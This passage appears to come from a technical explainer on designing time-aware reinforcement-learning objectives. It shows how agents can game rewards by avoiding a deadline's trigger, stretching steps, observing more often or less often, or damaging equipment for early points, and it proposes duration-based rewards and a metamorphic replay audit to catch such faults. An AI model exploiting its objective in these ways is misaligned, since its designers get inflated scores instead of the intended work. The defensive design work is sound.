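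An agent can meet the rule about returning within 30 steps by never visiting a target. The full requirement prevents this by also including both visits. A designer who sets a deadline therefore has to require the event that starts it, unless avoiding that event is acceptable.

The deadline is also measured in steps. Thirty steps last 0.6 seconds if each takes 0.02 seconds, but 6 seconds if each takes 0.2 seconds, so an agent could gain time by taking longer steps. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also measures time in steps. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), one task gives a reward of 1 − 0.9n/n_max for opening a door in n steps. With a limit of 100 steps, opening it in 50 steps earns 0.55. An agent that could combine the same movements into five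 long actions would earn 0.955.

The reward machine also checks the requirement only when the agent observes the environment. If the safe range ends at 6 metres, a cart could swing out to 7 metres and back between two observations without the machine detecting a violation. The cart could also pass through a target unobserved, and the timer would never start. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fill the gaps between observations by interpolation, but a straight line between two safe positions would also miss the swing to 7 metres. The designer needs a monitor that checks the requirement between the agent's decisions.

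The last weakness is in the reward itself. In the worked example of Bozkurt and colleagues, the agent earns 0.1 per observation while it meets the requirement, with a discount of 0.9 per observation. The total for an agent that never breaks the rules is 1. An agent that breaks them after n observations scores

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

A cart that will leave the safe range in ten seconds scores 0.65 if the agent observes it once per second and 0.99997 if the agent observes it ten times per second. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum score of 1 meets the requirement with probability one, but a score very close to 1 guarantees little if the agent controls how often it observes.

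To fix this, the designer can make both the reward and the discount depend on duration. An interval of δ seconds earns 1 − e^(−βδ), and the discount for it is e^(−βδ). The terms then cancel, and an agent that breaks the rules at time t scores

1 − e^(−βt)

however often it observes. With β = 0.1 per second, the cart that leaves the safe range after ten seconds scores 0.63 in both cases.

### Auditing an objective by replaying a log

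The designer can test an objective for faults like these before training an agent on it. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing trained policies, describes metamorphic testing, a common solution when software testers don't know the right output for a given input. The tester specifies how the outputs for related inputs should compare, then checks whether they do. To test an objective this way, the designer checks that retiming leaves the score unchanged.

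*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind for models that predict how to run a power grid. It feeds a model several equivalent descriptions of the same grid and compares the answers. Adapted to timing, the audit has five steps:

1. Record what happens in the environment, including between decisions, with a clock the agent can't reach.
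2. For each log, decide which of the four retimings apply.
3. Generate several retimed versions of the log, with equal and unequal pieces and with the shortest and longest actions the agent may take.
4. Recompute each score with the code that training will use, including any bonuses, shaping rewards and discounts.
5. Look at the largest change in the score, not the average change, and keep any log on which the recomputation fails.

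The audit replays the recorded events instead of running the policy again, because the policy might act differently if its decision points changed. Twenty versions of one log count as one test case because they all describe the same events.

The next table applies the audit to the steady agent's log.

| Version of the log | Points per decision | Total with a bonus of 1 per decision | Mean of each decision's rate | Total points over total time | Total discounted by e^(−0.01t) |
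|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 60.1 |
| Split each job into 9.9 s and 0.1 s | 5 | 120 | 50 | 1 | 60.1 |
| Merge the jobs in pairs | 20 | 105 | 1 | 1 | 60.1 |
| Add a 0.01 s status check to the start of each job | 5 | 120 | 0.5 | 1 | 60.1 |
| Move the decision points 5 s later | 9.1 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 60.1 |

The first three objectives fail. The mean of each decision's rate stays at 1 in two of the four tests, so a designer who ran only those two would wrongly accept it.

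The audit's replay can also reveal coding errors that checking the designer's formula would miss, because the formula itself is correct. Suppose the program correctly adds up the points earned during an action but discounts them all as if they arrived when the action ended. Merging the jobs in pairs then lowers the discounted total from 60.1 to 57.1, because half the jobs count as finishing ten seconds late.

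Passing the audit doesn't prove that an objective is immune to retiming, since the agent may find a pattern that nobody tried. To prove immunity, the designer needs an algebraic argument, such as the cancellation in the deadline reward above. The audit also can't detect a false clock if the log uses the same clock.

### What the audit misses

An objective can pass every retiming test and still allow mixed exploits, as the inspection robot with the excessive time penalty showed.

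A discount can cause the same problem. Suppose a sixth agent earns 65 points after one second by damaging its equipment, then can't work for the remaining 99 seconds. Its discounted total is 64.4, compared with 60.1 for the steady agent, which earns 100 points before discounting. Both totals stay the same under every retiming. If the designer wants as many points as possible in 100 seconds, the discount rate is too high, but if early points are worth more to the designer, the sixth agent may be doing the right thing. The audit can't distinguish these cases because they differ only in what the designer wants.

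To look for mixed exploits, the designer has to compare behaviours that differ in what they achieve. The designer can list several such behaviours, rank them by the reference objective, and check whether the measured objective gives the same ranking. The designer can also vary the discount rate or the time penalty and see where the ranking changes. In this example, the steady agent ranks higher at any discount rate below about 0.0085 per second, so a designer who chose 0.01 because it is a round number would have good reason to reconsider.
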